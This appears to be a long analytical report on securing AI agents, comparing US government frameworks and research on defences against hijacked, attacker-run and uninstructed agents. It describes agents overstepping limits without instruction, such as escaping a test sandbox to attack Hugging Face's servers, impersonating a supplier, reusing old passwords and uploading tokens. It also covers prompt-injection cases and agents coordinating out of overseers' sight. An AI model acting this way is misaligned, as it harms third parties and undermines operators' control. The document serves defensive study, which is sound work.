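On the day of CISA's alert, the FBI began Countershift, a campaign that runs until 1 March 2027. All 55 of its field offices take part, with help from CISA and the NSA, and any organisation can join, from the largest companies to county governments. Hale (2026), in *As Threats Evolve, FBI Helps Operators Keep Pace*, lists six changes in the threat, each with a defensive action:

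| Change in the threat | What the FBI recommends |
|---|---|
| Attackers use automated tools to break in faster | Defend at machine speed: decide beforehand who can act in an emergency, check that protection reaches every affected system, and cut off hijacked accounts |
| Attackers steal passwords and keys built into software | Know what each key can reach and how to disable it |
| Attackers hide malicious code in trusted companies' updates | Check updates before installing them, and be ready to remove a bad one quickly |
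| Organisations connect AI tools to their systems faster than they secure them | Use AI for defence, limit what it can do, and require a person's approval for important decisions |
| Attackers pose as applicants, employees or vendors, increasingly with help from AI | Confirm people's identities before giving them access |
| An attack or outage disables the systems needed for recovery | Plan how to keep essential services running, and make sure systems are safe before restoring them |

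Countershift is broader than CISA's alert because the fourth row covers limits on a company's own AI tools. These limits reduce the harm from hijacking and from uninstructed actions, while most of the other rows concern outside attackers. The campaign therefore covers both attacks on agents and attacks by agents, though it gives each only a line or two.

Defence at machine speed can conflict with human approval for important decisions, because approval takes time. Leatherman proposes deciding in advance which protections take effect automatically and who can approve a response that might interrupt an essential service. At the furniture company, software could lock a suspicious account at once, but only a named manager could shut down the ordering system. This lets the company make the slow decision before an attack, but only for situations it anticipated.

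Security specialists mostly welcomed the two announcements, though some complained about timing and money. Harry Thomas, of the security company Frenos, told Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, that the government was late. He wants the FBI to act as soon as it sees the same attack at three companies, so that a fourth hears about it in time. Thomas and Louis Eichenbaum, of ColorTokens, both called for federal funding for round-the-clock monitoring that small operators could share. Their companies sell security products and could benefit from such spending, but the problem they describe is real, because a small water utility can adopt the FBI's first recommendation and still have no one on duty overnight to read the alerts.

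### Source and target

The October practices distinguish a control incident, in which an AI system is the source of the trouble, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or information is the target. Federal law already defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that endangers, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system, or that breaks or threatens to break the law or security policies.

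An event can be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident. The attack on Hugging Face was a control incident because OpenAI's agents caused it without instruction, and a cybersecurity incident because it targeted Hugging Face's servers. Each can also occur alone. A person who steals a password causes a cybersecurity incident with no agent involved, and the agencies mention agents that move physical machinery or make payments without authority as control incidents outside the cyber domain. The two categories probably overlap more than the agencies suggest, because the legal definition of a cybersecurity incident includes violations of security policies, and an agent that breaks its operator's controls will often violate such a policy.

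Hijacking falls outside the category of control incidents. In a footnote, the agencies count actions that result from an adversarial prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor as instructed, even though the operator never wanted them, so they don't treat such actions as the primary cause of a control incident. The distinction is practical because the developer of an agent that oversteps on its own may need to change its training, while the operator of a hijacked agent first needs to find and block whatever the attacker planted.

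An operator often can't tell these cases apart at the start. Suppose the furniture company finds that its agent has paid a stranger. The agent may have been hijacked by hidden text in an invoice, or it may have misread a genuine invoice, which may be a control incident. The company has to study the agent's records to learn which happened, so it should stop the agent and call the bank first.

The NSA's press release adds to the confusion by defining control incidents more loosely, as significant actions with real-world effects "outside of the user's intent". A hijacking would fit that definition, since the clerk did not intend to pay the stranger. A harmless escape from a test environment might not fit, although the joint document clearly covers incidents that stay inside the company.

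### One company's agent steers another's

Uninstructed action and hijacking can also occur in the same incident. Suppose the invoice agent, which was told only to check and pay bills, still lacks its delivery note and writes to a timber supplier's customer service agent. It words its message as an order from the supplier's head office, and the supplier's agent replies with a file of every customer's deliveries.

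The furniture company has had a control incident if the message counts as significant, and the leak of customer records suggests it should. Neither the company nor an adversary directed the agent to impersonate anyone, and the agencies' examples of control incidents include unauthorised communication with outside parties.

The supplier has had a cybersecurity incident, because customers' data leaked. Whether it has also had a control incident depends on the phrase "adversarial source", which the agencies' definitions don't explain. If an adversary has to intend harm, there was none here. The supplier's agent then acted without direction from its operator or an adversary, so its action was uninstructed and counts as a control incident. This is a strange result, because the agent did exactly what a message told it to do. If any text that subverts an agent counts as adversarial, whoever or whatever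 wrote it, the agent was hijacked and there was no control incident.

The broader reading of "adversarial" seems better. The supplier's agent failed as it would in any other prompt injection, and the supplier needs the same repairs whether the message came from a fraudster or a badly behaved agent. The broader reading also describes the whole chain simply, with the furniture company's agent as the source and the supplier's data as the target.

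But it leaves the practices on control incidents with the company least likely to notice one. From the furniture company's side, the agent asked for a delivery note, received one and paid the bill. The supplier can see that data has leaked, but it may spend days looking for a criminal when none was involved. Only the furniture company's logs show what happened, and the company has no reason to read them until the supplier calls.

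This problem arises because the agents have different operators. OpenAI ran all the agents that steered each other in July, so a single control incident covered their exchanges. Agents from different companies are bound to deal with each other more as businesses adopt them, and the invoice agent's job is mostly dealing with other companies' agents.

NIST may be able to settle the matter, because it has begun to look at both kinds of incident together. Its May workshop on incident management, which drew more than 400 participants, covered both. Its listed next steps include updating SP 800-61, its general guide to cybersecurity incidents, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

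### Do the October practices leave victims exposed?

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the October practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". Ariel Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which sells detection and incident response for cloud systems, and would gain if potential victims spent more on their own preparations. That is a reason to check the objection against the document, which includes some material for victims.

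The second practice includes the channel through which affected third parties can report an incident to the operator, and the eighth is to coordinate with affected parties. The ninth and tenth, notifying the government and informing the public, could help victims who have not yet discovered an intrusion. This gives outsiders more than the OWASP list or the Five Eyes guidance did. The practices on monitoring and shutdown also protect outsiders indirectly.

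Much of the objection still holds, because nearly all of this help depends on an operator knowing that its agent is responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion several days before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. Until then, a reporting channel at OpenAI would have been of little use, because Hugging Face didn't know whom to call and OpenAI couldn't have coordinated with a victim it didn't know about. The practices are also voluntary, so a victim can't insist that an operator follow any of them.

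Potential victims can get more practical help from the documents about criminals. CISA's ten actions work against an intruding agent whether a gang directs it or nobody does, so a company like Hugging Face has good reason to follow them. Countershift also gives victims somewhere to report. Sanders (2026) writes in *FBI launches new plan to protect Americans from cyberattacks* that the campaign aims to speed up contact between the FBI and victims, many of whom get in touch only after an attack. If operators also notified the government promptly, officials could match a report of a runaway agent with a report of an unexplained intrusion. That might have spared Hugging Face and OpenAI several days of uncertainty in July, but only if OpenAI had recognised its own incident sooner.

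Advice can have consequences even without legal force. John Strand, the owner of Black Hills Information Security, told Zurier that organisations may have to answer for what they did after a government warning. That could be hard on victims, such as a rural hospital that ignored CISA's alert before a break-in. The same reasoning should apply to an AI developer that ignored the October practices before its agents attacked someone, though it is unclear how much weight a court would give those practices.

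## Controls that work in both directions, and controls that work in one

The frameworks recommend many of the same controls, most of which sit between the model and whatever the agent could affect. These controls restrict actions, so they can work whether an action results from an outsider's text or the agent's own plan. But an operator has to install them and leave them on, and a fraudster running his own agent has no reason to do so.

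Two of the earlier stories show how the controls differ. In one, a stranger sends the furniture company an invoice containing instructions for its agent to pay him and write to every supplier. In the other, a delivery note is missing, so the agent logs in to the supplier's system with a password from an old email.

| Control | The stranger's invoice | The missing delivery note |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived credentials | Limit what the agent can reach, and for how long | Don't affect a password that the supplier issued |
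| Least privilege for each task | Blocks the emails, but not the payment if the task is to pay bills | Blocks the login if the task doesn't include outside systems |
| Keeping data from choosing actions | Stops the invoice from adding actions, but not from supplying a false account number | Blocks the login unless the original plan included it |
| Checks on outgoing actions | Hold a payment to an unknown account | Hold the connection to the supplier |
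| Isolation | Keeps the agent away from other files and systems | Blocks the connection if the supplier isn't on the approved list |
| Logs | Show which document came before the payment | Show that no outsider's text was involved |
| Fast stop | Prevents further payments and emails | Ends the agent's session on the supplier's system |

### Credentials for one person and one job

An agent with a permanent key to the company's bank account can use it at any time and for any purpose. With short-lived credentials, an identity service issues a token (a signed digital pass) when a clerk asks the agent to process a bill. *AI Identity* (2026) describes "on-behalf-of" methods, in which the agent exchanges proof of the clerk's request for its own token instead of impersonating the clerk. The bank key can be kept in a vault. The agent gives the vault a reference to the key, and the vault either makes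 the call to the bank or returns a token that works only for that call. If the vault makes the call, hidden text in an invoice can't make the agent reveal the key, because the agent never sees it.

In *AGENTCAP* (2026), a token lists the agent, the action, the resource, the stated purpose, an expiry time, a maximum number of calls and a reference to an audit record. Before each call, a gateway checks that the token is still valid, has calls left, is presented by the right agent and matches the request. An agent can pass a job to another agent only with a token for the same action and resource. If the first token allows *b* calls, expires at time *e* and permits *d* further handovers, the second must satisfy *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e* and *d*′ < *d*. Because each handover reduces *d*, the chain of handovers must end.

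Common token systems don't enforce this kind of narrowing. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that they can record who acted for whom without reducing anyone's authority. For example, the invoice agent could give a second agent full access to the ledger for a filing job, and the record of the handover would still be accurate.

In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) measured the effect of narrow tokens by recording each action a model chose after reading malicious text, then replaying it with different credentials. With a broad token, 8.9–37.8% of the decisions did harm, depending on the model. With tokens limited to the task's actions and resources, none did, even though the models were hijacked just as often, and the service never refused a permitted request. This was an easy case, because Hagverdiyev wrote the correct permissions for all 128 scenarios by hand and used only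 small models.

### Least privilege for each task

Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, uses a language model to work out what each task needs. The model receives only the user's request and the list of available tools. Before the agent reads any outside material, the model writes a plan that names the permitted tools, any details the request fixes (such as a recipient), and the order of steps where one depends on another. Ordinary code then compares every call with the plan, so an injected instruction can't expand what the plan permits.

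Shavit tested this on logs of an older agent running a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The full audit cut the attack success rate from 45.7% to 3.3%, but it also flagged 40% of harmless tasks. A looser version ignored the order of steps and let the agent look up the user's own data freely. It blocked 8.8% of harmless tasks, and 4.3% of attacks succeeded. The list of permitted tools provided most of the protection, while the rules about order caused the most false alarms.

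In a live trial with a current agent, no attack worked even without the audit, so a company can't tell from Shavit's figures how much the audit would add to a newer model. The company still has reason to want the audit, because stronger attackers do succeed against newer models and because the audit might also catch an action nobody requested.

Add-ons can give an agent more access than its operator realises. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 published "skills", which are packages of instructions and tools that extend an agent, and found that 6,590 of them (almost 10%) could do more than the user's task required. Its restrictions cut these unneeded actions by about 89% while legitimate tasks still finished.

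The invoice agent's plan for "pay this week's bills" doesn't need to include mass emails or logging in to a supplier's system. But it must include payments, and the agent has to get the suppliers' account numbers from somewhere other than the clerk's request. The stranger could therefore still achieve their main aim under least privilege.

### Keeping untrusted data from choosing actions

CaMeL, a design from 2025, divides the work between two models. A planning model receives the clerk's request but not the invoice. It writes a short program that opens the invoice, extracts the supplier, amount and account number, compares them with the order, and pays if they match. A reading model extracts those details but can't use any tools. Separate software runs the program and tracks which values came from the invoice.

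If the invoice contains an instruction to email every supplier, only the reading model receives it, and that model can't send email. Whoever wrote the invoice can still make the model return a false account number, and the program would then pay that account. CaMeL therefore also needs rules about data, such as a ban on payments to account numbers that appear only in an invoice.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL without such rules on teams of agents. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate across five models from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 already resisted every attack, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might have succeeded. On a separate set of office and industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by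 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

The remaining attacks all succeeded when one agent put text from an untrusted document into a message and the next agent treated the whole message as its user's instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this with separate channels for instructions and data, which reduced successful attacks to zero and lowered usefulness by another 3.2 points. Their fix works for agents in a hierarchy, where one agent legitimately instructs another. It's harder to apply when the furniture company's agent writes to a supplier's agent, because the supplier's agent has to treat the entire message as untrusted and still respond to the request in it.

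The cost is much higher for tasks that nobody can plan in advance. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, wrote 60 tasks in which the agent has to change its plan as it goes and follow some helpful outside instructions, such as a website's request to log in first. In AgentDojo, the test that most of these studies use, only 6 of 97 tasks require such replanning. These are the results for GPT-4o on the new tasks:

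| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Filter that selects tools at the start | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent, which updates permissions during the task | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT, which checks departures from an initial plan | 30.0% | 0.8% |

An agent that completes no tasks is secure but useless. However, Li and colleagues also told the agents not to ask users for confirmation, which rules out a sensible way to handle surprises. The furniture company could use a fixed plan for routine bills and send exceptions, such as a missing delivery note, to a clerk. *Twin Agent* (2026) offers a compromise in which one agent explores the untrusted material and passes only short hints to another agent that acts. This keeps more of the original usefulness but has no formal guarantee.

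### Checks on outgoing actions

An outgoing check examines a proposed action just before it takes effect. It has to come first because, as *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) notes, scanning a bank's acknowledgement of a transfer can't undo the transfer.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes software that turns a company's written policy into fixed rules in code, which allow or refuse each call an agent makes. In a banking test, the main rule let the agent pay only people the user had named or had paid before. Attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time without the rules and never with them. The share of harmless tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, although with only 16 tasks the size of the drop is uncertain.

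One of the lost tasks was paying a genuine bill from a payee whose account number appeared only in the bill. A furniture company with regular suppliers could tolerate this, since a clerk could approve each new payee once. But if a clerk approves one fraudulent payment, the stranger's account joins the payment history and the rule will allow later payments to it. The rule also permits payments to anyone already in the history, and in 8 of 288 attacks the agent sent the money to such a payee.

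Such rules are hard to write correctly. A language model turned the policy "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the tools for logging in. In an airline test, Yu and colleagues had to repair or reject 37% of the model's candidate rules for defects like this.

Other checks use a model to judge whether an action is dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the company's automatic check with human approval. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among their coding agent's requests for permission. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less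 careful than usual. But real users approve 97% of permission requests, which suggests that many of them don't read closely either.

In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of the 720 injection attempts against each of three Claude models worked with the check on. This is little evidence that the check helps, because only 0.09% worked on average without it. The test gives better evidence about OpenAI's equivalent, which cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. In a different test, Anthropic's check still missed 7% of attacks after improvements. The research company Apollo Research had designed those attacks to find weaknesses.

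The same check works on actions that nobody requested. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such cases, including an agent that deleted shared code after misreading an instruction and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. The check stopped an agent that tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. The invoice agent did much the same when it couldn't get its delivery note. Among sessions that Anthropic had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap.

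According to *The Framing Gap* (2026), a limit on each outgoing call doesn't guarantee a limit on several calls together. A company that caps single payments at $1,000 should therefore also cap the day's total.

### The invoice agent in numbers

Suppose the furniture company's agent receives 1,000 injection attempts a year, and each has a 0.5% chance of hijacking it. The company should expect 1,000 × 0.005 = 5 successful attacks a year. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%.

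Now suppose an outgoing check stops 95% of the hijacked agent's payments. Each attempt then has a 0.025% chance of succeeding, so the company should expect one successful attack every four years on average. That is a large improvement, but the chance of at least one successful attack in a given year is still about 22%, and few companies would consider the problem solved at that level of risk.

These figures assume that each attempt has the same chance of success whatever happened to the others. They also assume that the check works equally well on every attack that has fooled the agent. The results change when either assumption fails:

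| Hypothetical case | Expected successes a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 5 | 99.3% |
| Check stops 95% | 0.25 | 22% |
| Check stops 89% | 0.55 | 42% |
| Texts that fool the agent often fool the check too, so it stops only 50% | 2.5 | 92% |
| The attempts are 10 batches of 100 identical invoices, and each batch gets through completely or not at all; check stops 95% of batches | 0.25 | 0.25%, but with 100 payments at once |

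The 50% case is a real danger if the agent and the check run on similar models, since a text that works on one may also work on the other. A fixed rule about payees avoids this, but a 95% success rate for the rule would depend on which payments attackers try, because it stops every payment to a new account and none to an old one. Attackers who learn about the rule can choose old accounts.

In the batch case, the company will probably see no fraud for many years and then lose a lot of money in one day. A daily spending limit would help more here than a slightly better check.

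The check's value also depends on what happens to the payments it holds. Suppose the company handles 20,000 genuine invoices a year and the check holds 5% of them, or 1,000, for a clerk to review. The clerk also receives the 4.75 fraudulent payments that the check is expected to catch, about one for every 210 genuine ones. If clerks spotted only 13.6% of the fraudulent payments, the same rate as the testers in Anthropic's study, they would approve about 4.1 of them. Adding the 0.25 that the check misses gives about 4.35 successful frauds a year, only slightly fewer than the original five. Clerks reviewing payments may well be more careful than testers reviewing commands, but the company shouldn't count on it. Requiring clerks to phone the supplier on a number already on file is a much stronger safeguard than having them click "approve".

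### Isolation and logs, as in operating systems

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) argues that computer science solved many of these problems decades ago. An operating system doesn't trust the people who use it. Its core, the kernel, decides which files and devices each program may use, and keeps programs out of each other's memory. Pirch and colleagues want the software around an agent to act as the kernel and treat the language model as an untrusted user, whom anyone might deceive. They think operating-system research has already addressed the four "knowledge gaps" that Deng and colleagues identified in 2024, and would rather use that work than build new frameworks.

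Isolation is the clearest example of a control that works in both directions. The operator runs the agent in a sandbox with limited access to files, a list of network addresses it may contact, and no stored passwords. Each tool should see only the data for its own step, and users' sessions should be kept separate. These restrictions have to cover every route out of the sandbox. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped through a shared service for installing software.

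Pirch and colleagues tested whether developers' security measures worked in OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that runs on its user's own computer, and three similar agents. They tried 16 attacks, mostly with the recommended settings, and counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three tries:

| Agent | Design | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features | 16 of 16 |
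| NemoClaw | Runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox | 11 of 16 |
| Nanobot | Small and simple | 7 of 15 that applied |
| IronClaw | Security first | 7 of 12 that applied |

OpenClaw failed every test, although its developers publish a formal threat model. Sandboxes helped the agents that had them. All five attacks on protected parts of the system worked against OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, but at most one worked against each of the other three agents. None of the four kept one user's data from other users, and all of them would send messages to people who had never contacted them. The last failure matters to third parties because a hijacked agent would use it to reach the furniture company's suppliers.

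The main tests used Qwen3.5, a downloadable Chinese model. Pirch and colleagues conclude that the choice of model made little difference to many of the attacks. Their results for OpenClaw don't support this very well, because only 5 of the 16 attacks worked when OpenClaw ran on GPT-5.5. But they didn't adapt those attacks to GPT-5.5, and on IronClaw, where they adapted some, 6 of the 7 still worked.

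Operating systems also offer a model for logs. The software around the agent, not the agent, should record each action along with the token, the clerk, the agent and the material the agent had just read, and keep the record where the agent can't rewrite it. In the tests, attackers could alter the logs of three of the four agents. A good log can help the company tell a hijacking from an action the agent took without instructions, and find other payments with the same cause, but it doesn't prevent a bad payment.

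Logs are less useful between companies. *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard that lets every service in a chain of agents trace an action back to the person who started it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, cites a formal result that one unverifiable agent in a chain undermines the verification of every agent after it.

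Operating-system security supplies much of what agents need, and the four agents would be safer if each adopted the protections the others already have. But it doesn't provide a way to tell instructions from data in ordinary language, as Pirch and colleagues acknowledge, and it can't determine whether a permitted payment is going to the right account.

### Stopping an agent

When something goes wrong, the operator needs to withdraw the agent's authority, because the model may not stop when asked. With tokens like those in *AGENTCAP*, the operator marks the token as revoked, and the gateway refuses the next call. The gateway must check for revocation because anyone can verify the token's signature without contacting the issuer. A service that checked only the signature would keep accepting a revoked token until it expired.

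Revoking access is more complicated when an agent works for several people. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes VERA, a system that withdraws one person's grant but leaves a shared agent running if someone else's grant is still valid. This is convenient when an employee leaves the company, but it could also leave a hijacked agent running, so the operator also needs a way to revoke every grant at once.

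Some stops can be automatic. For example, Claude Code returns to manual approval after the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. This also catches an agent that keeps looking for a way around a refusal. But stopping an agent doesn't reverse the payments it has already made. If the invoice agent pays two bills a minute and the company takes half an hour to react, 60 payments will have gone out.

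### Attacks that pass from one part to another

*CONTINUITY* (2026) explains why an operator can't rely on a single control from this list. A permission to pay may not specify the account that will receive the money. Software that tracks where data came from may not control every route out of the system. And if one component discards the record that an account number came from a stranger's invoice, a later check has no basis for rejecting the number.

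*Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) traces attacks through four layers of OpenClaw: what the model reads, the tools it uses, what it stores, and the schedules and outside services it connects to. In the invoice agent's case, hidden text in an invoice (first layer) could make the agent change a supplier's bank details (second) and save the new details in its notes (third). A scheduled payment run (fourth) would then pay the wrong account every Friday. The filter for incoming documents could have caught the invoice only when it arrived.

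Research doesn't cover these layers evenly. Of the 19 studies that Xu and Chen compare, 13 are mainly about what the model reads or which tools it uses, two are about stored information, and two are about outside services and automation. Only two of the 19 propose a full defence. Xu and Chen's OpenClaw attack is a plausible scenario based on the product's documentation, not an experiment, so it shows where to put controls but not how often such an attack chain would succeed.

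### When the operator is the attacker

None of these controls restrains a fraudster who sends forged invoices with his own agent. He runs the software around the model, so he can give the agent permanent credentials, remove the approval step and delete the logs. He may keep the sandbox, but only to protect his own computer. Even controls built into a product don't restrain him if he can edit the code or switch to another product.

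If an attacker uses a commercial model, the provider still has some control, because the model runs on its computers and every request passes through them. Filters check each request and refuse the plainly harmful ones. Other software looks for suspicious patterns across an account, because a series of harmless-looking requests can add up to an attack. Staff can then investigate, close the account and warn the victims, as Anthropic did after the 2025 espionage campaign.

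This doesn't work on downloaded models, and it works best when the requests themselves look dangerous. A request for a reminder about an unpaid invoice looks like ordinary business, so the provider may notice the fraud only because one account is writing for dozens of unrelated firms. Attackers can also pose as security testers, as those in the espionage campaign did, or spread their work over several accounts. Stricter filters would catch more attackers but also block more defenders, as Hugging Face's staff found in July.

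Misuse detection can also help when an agent has been hijacked or is acting without instructions, because the provider may notice that it is attacking someone even if its operator hasn't. The provider would then have to contact the operator rather than simply treat them as a criminal.

Potential victims have to deal with the attacks that providers miss. Their defences don't depend on knowing who sent an agent or why. A firm that confirms every new bank account by phone is protected against a forged invoice, whether it comes from a fraudster's agent, a hijacked agent or a human. The basic measures against intrusions are those in CISA's November alert, such as installing updates promptly and exposing fewer systems to the internet. Decoys can also slow intruders and alert defenders.

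Defenders can also use agents to respond at the attackers' speed. In *PocketAgents* (2026), small defending agents investigated signs of an intrusion and could block network connections. In 13 of 18 trials, they contained the attack on the first computer with no files stolen, blocking it 26–76 seconds after the first request to the model. In three other trials, the model's provider rejected the request before the investigation began. Every trial included an attack, so the results don't show how often such agents would block legitimate traffic. For the furniture company, a false alarm that blocks the ordering system for a day might cost more than a small fraud.

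### Hardening that also helps attackers

Training a model to resist injection helps defend against attacks on agents but makes attacks by agents harder to stop, because it also protects attackers' agents from planted text of the kind that Heckel and Pasquini tested in 2024.

Controls outside the model mostly avoid this problem. The furniture company's rule about payees does not help an attacker. He could copy a design like CaMeL to protect his agent from planted text, but the agent would be less useful to him. Breaking into an unfamiliar network requires constant replanning, and CaMeL completed none of the tasks in *AgentDyn* that require it. Resistance from training comes with the model, so he gets it without that loss.

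Developers should probably harden their models against injection anyway. Legitimate agents read untrusted text every day and need the protection, while planted text helps a defender only if an attacker's agent reads it and obeys. As models improve, defenders will need decoys that work without injection.

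## What the frameworks leave out, and what a combined one would contain

No single framework deals properly with all three causes of harm from agents, and most protect the agent's operator first:

| Framework | Hijacked agent | Attacker-operated agent | Uninstructed action | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers' threshold policies (2023–24) | No | Yes | In part | Third parties |
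| MAESTRO (2025) | Yes | In part | Barely | Operator |
| ATFAA and SHIELD (2025) | Yes | Barely | Barely | Operator |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2025) | Yes | Barely | In part | Operator and users |
| Five Eyes guidance (May 2026) | Yes | Barely | Yes | Operator |
| Practices by NIST, NSA and CISA (October 2026) | No | No | Yes | Operator, and third parties in part |
| NIST draft taxonomy (November 2026) | Yes | Barely | Barely | Operator and users |
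| CISA alert (November 2026) | No | Yes | No | Potential victims |

"No" means a framework doesn't address the cause, but its controls may still help. CISA's advice to install updates promptly, for example, works against any intruder.

Together, the May guidance and the CISA alert give a company advice on every cause. The remaining gaps mostly concern people outside the company, incidents that neither document fully covers, and the lack of evidence for the advice.

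### The agent as a possible attacker

Of the documents written for operators, only the October practices do much to help outsiders, and they mostly help after the harm has happened. An operator could follow all ten practices without deciding how much damage its agent may do to a supplier before a person steps in.

That decision belongs in the threat model, the statement of what a company is protecting and from whom. Companies naturally list an agent there as an asset, but they should also list it as a possible attacker. *AI Security Priorities*, the research agenda from July 2026, calls for threat models of this kind because agents combine the difficulties of securing against insiders and outsiders. Companies usually trust a few insiders with wide access and give many outsiders very little. An agent may have an employee's access and run as thousands of copies, too many to monitor with the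 labour-intensive methods that companies use for staff.

The agenda also proposes cataloguing how agents differ from human attackers. Agents can run thousands of probes at once and coordinate with copies of themselves, but they can't plug in a USB device or read a password in a notebook without human help. The furniture company could use that limitation by requiring a person to touch a physical security key before a large payment goes out.

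However, this part of the agenda covers attacks on the infrastructure that hosts the agent. A timber merchant's computers aren't part of the furniture company's infrastructure, so the company could build the threat model the agenda describes and still leave out its suppliers.

The experts behind the agenda ranked this work fifth for cost-effectiveness but didn't place it among their ten most important priorities. Both rankings are weak evidence, because only 14 people rated importance in a workshop and seven others rated effort. Four of the twelve authors also disclose ties to companies that sell testing or oversight of AI. The argument about insiders and outsiders doesn't depend on the rankings, and the Hugging Face intrusion, which involved about 700 agents, supports it.

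A threat model for the invoice agent that includes outsiders might contain these entries:

| Role of the agent | What could go wrong | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | A stranger's invoice changes a supplier's saved account number | A clerk confirms every change by phone |
| Possible attacker of the company | It pays the same bills twice | A daily cap on payments |
| Possible attacker of suppliers | It sends fraudulent emails to everyone in the ledger | A daily cap on messages to outsiders |
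| Possible attacker of suppliers | It logs in with a password from an old email | It may use only credentials that the company issued for the task |

Operators are most likely to overlook the last two limits. Suppose the ledger lists 400 suppliers and the agent may write to ten a day without a clerk's approval. A hijacker could then reach ten suppliers on the first day instead of 400, and the company would have a chance to notice. The limit adds little work, since a genuine announcement to all suppliers needs only one approval. Operators may have to add this limit themselves, because none of the four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested prevented unauthorised messages.

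### Incidents with more than one cause

The October practices cover actions an agent takes without instructions, and don't count an incident as a control incident if hijacking was the primary cause. The November taxonomy mostly does the reverse, covering hijacking and leaving out uninstructed actions. This division works when the cause is clear, but it is hard to apply when one company's agent, acting without instructions, hijacks another's, or when an operator doesn't yet know what happened.

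Companies had complained about the definitions before either document came out. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a summary of responses to CAISI's request for information, reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both argued that the incident definitions in federal law and in NIST's SP 800-61 don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

The objection is partly right, since an agent with valid credentials may seem to have "lawful authority" for what it does. But the legal definition also covers breaches of security policies, so if an operator's policy states what its agent may do, the definition covers the agent's breaches of that policy. Without such a policy, the operator may have no breach to classify.

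The October definition of a control incident fills much of this gap because it covers limits that are only implicit. But it also adds a second category with its own procedure, and operators have to know the cause of an incident before they can choose the right category.

A single incident record for both kinds of event would let an operator or a victim start work without knowing the cause. It would name the source and the target separately and allow "unknown" as an entry. Here is how such a record might have looked for the July intrusion:

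| Field | Hugging Face on 16 July | After the investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Source | AI agents | About 700 agents in an OpenAI test |
| Operator to contact | Unknown | OpenAI |
| Primary cause | Unknown | Uninstructed action |
| Contributing cause | Unknown | Messages from other agents |
| Target | Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face's servers |

*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on agents and security, matches each family of threats with one primary mechanism and up to two that amplify it. An incident record could handle mixed causes in the same way, by listing one primary cause and up to two contributing ones. The furniture company, whose agent impersonated a supplier's head office, would then enter "uninstructed action" as the primary cause and "hijacking" as the contributing cause of the supplier's leak.

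Baek and colleagues also allow several labels, for the parts of the agent an attack affects, the boundaries it crosses and the kind of security it breaks. But their scheme deliberately leaves out the order of events. An incident record needs that order because it shows which company has to act first.

### Harm that passes between companies' agents

MAESTRO, OWASP's list and the May guidance all cover groups of agents. But their controls mostly rely on an organisation that can see and adjust the whole group, and no organisation can do that when the agents belong to different companies.

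Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, argue that security in such groups is "non-compositional", meaning that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system. Suppose a supplier has 300 customers, each with an agent that may send at most 20 messages an hour. If a late lorry prompted all of them to ask about their deliveries, the supplier could receive up to 6,000 messages an hour, even though every customer's operator had set a sensible limit. The supplier would need its own limit on incoming requests, however thoroughly the customers tested their agents.

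Their scope includes anyone who can affect the agents or be affected by them, such as suppliers and bystanders as well as operators. This is much wider than the scope of the 2025 frameworks. The work criticizes those frameworks, but its contributors include Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, who introduced OWASP's ten entries. They present it as an extension of MAESTRO, not a replacement.

MAESTRO differs partly in its evidence. It lists known threats to working systems, while Schroeder de Witt and colleagues try to anticipate threats that groups of agents make possible but few people have observed. Their work is useful for designers, who can still change how agents communicate, but it gives a company little help in deciding how much to spend. The message boards in OpenAI's tests are a real example of unintended coordination, but even there, one operator could have stopped the connected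 agents together.

Agents may be able to coordinate through messages that an overseer can't distinguish from harmless ones, even if the overseer reads everything. If so, an operator that only checks what its agents write could miss the coordination, which makes limits on what the agents can do more important.

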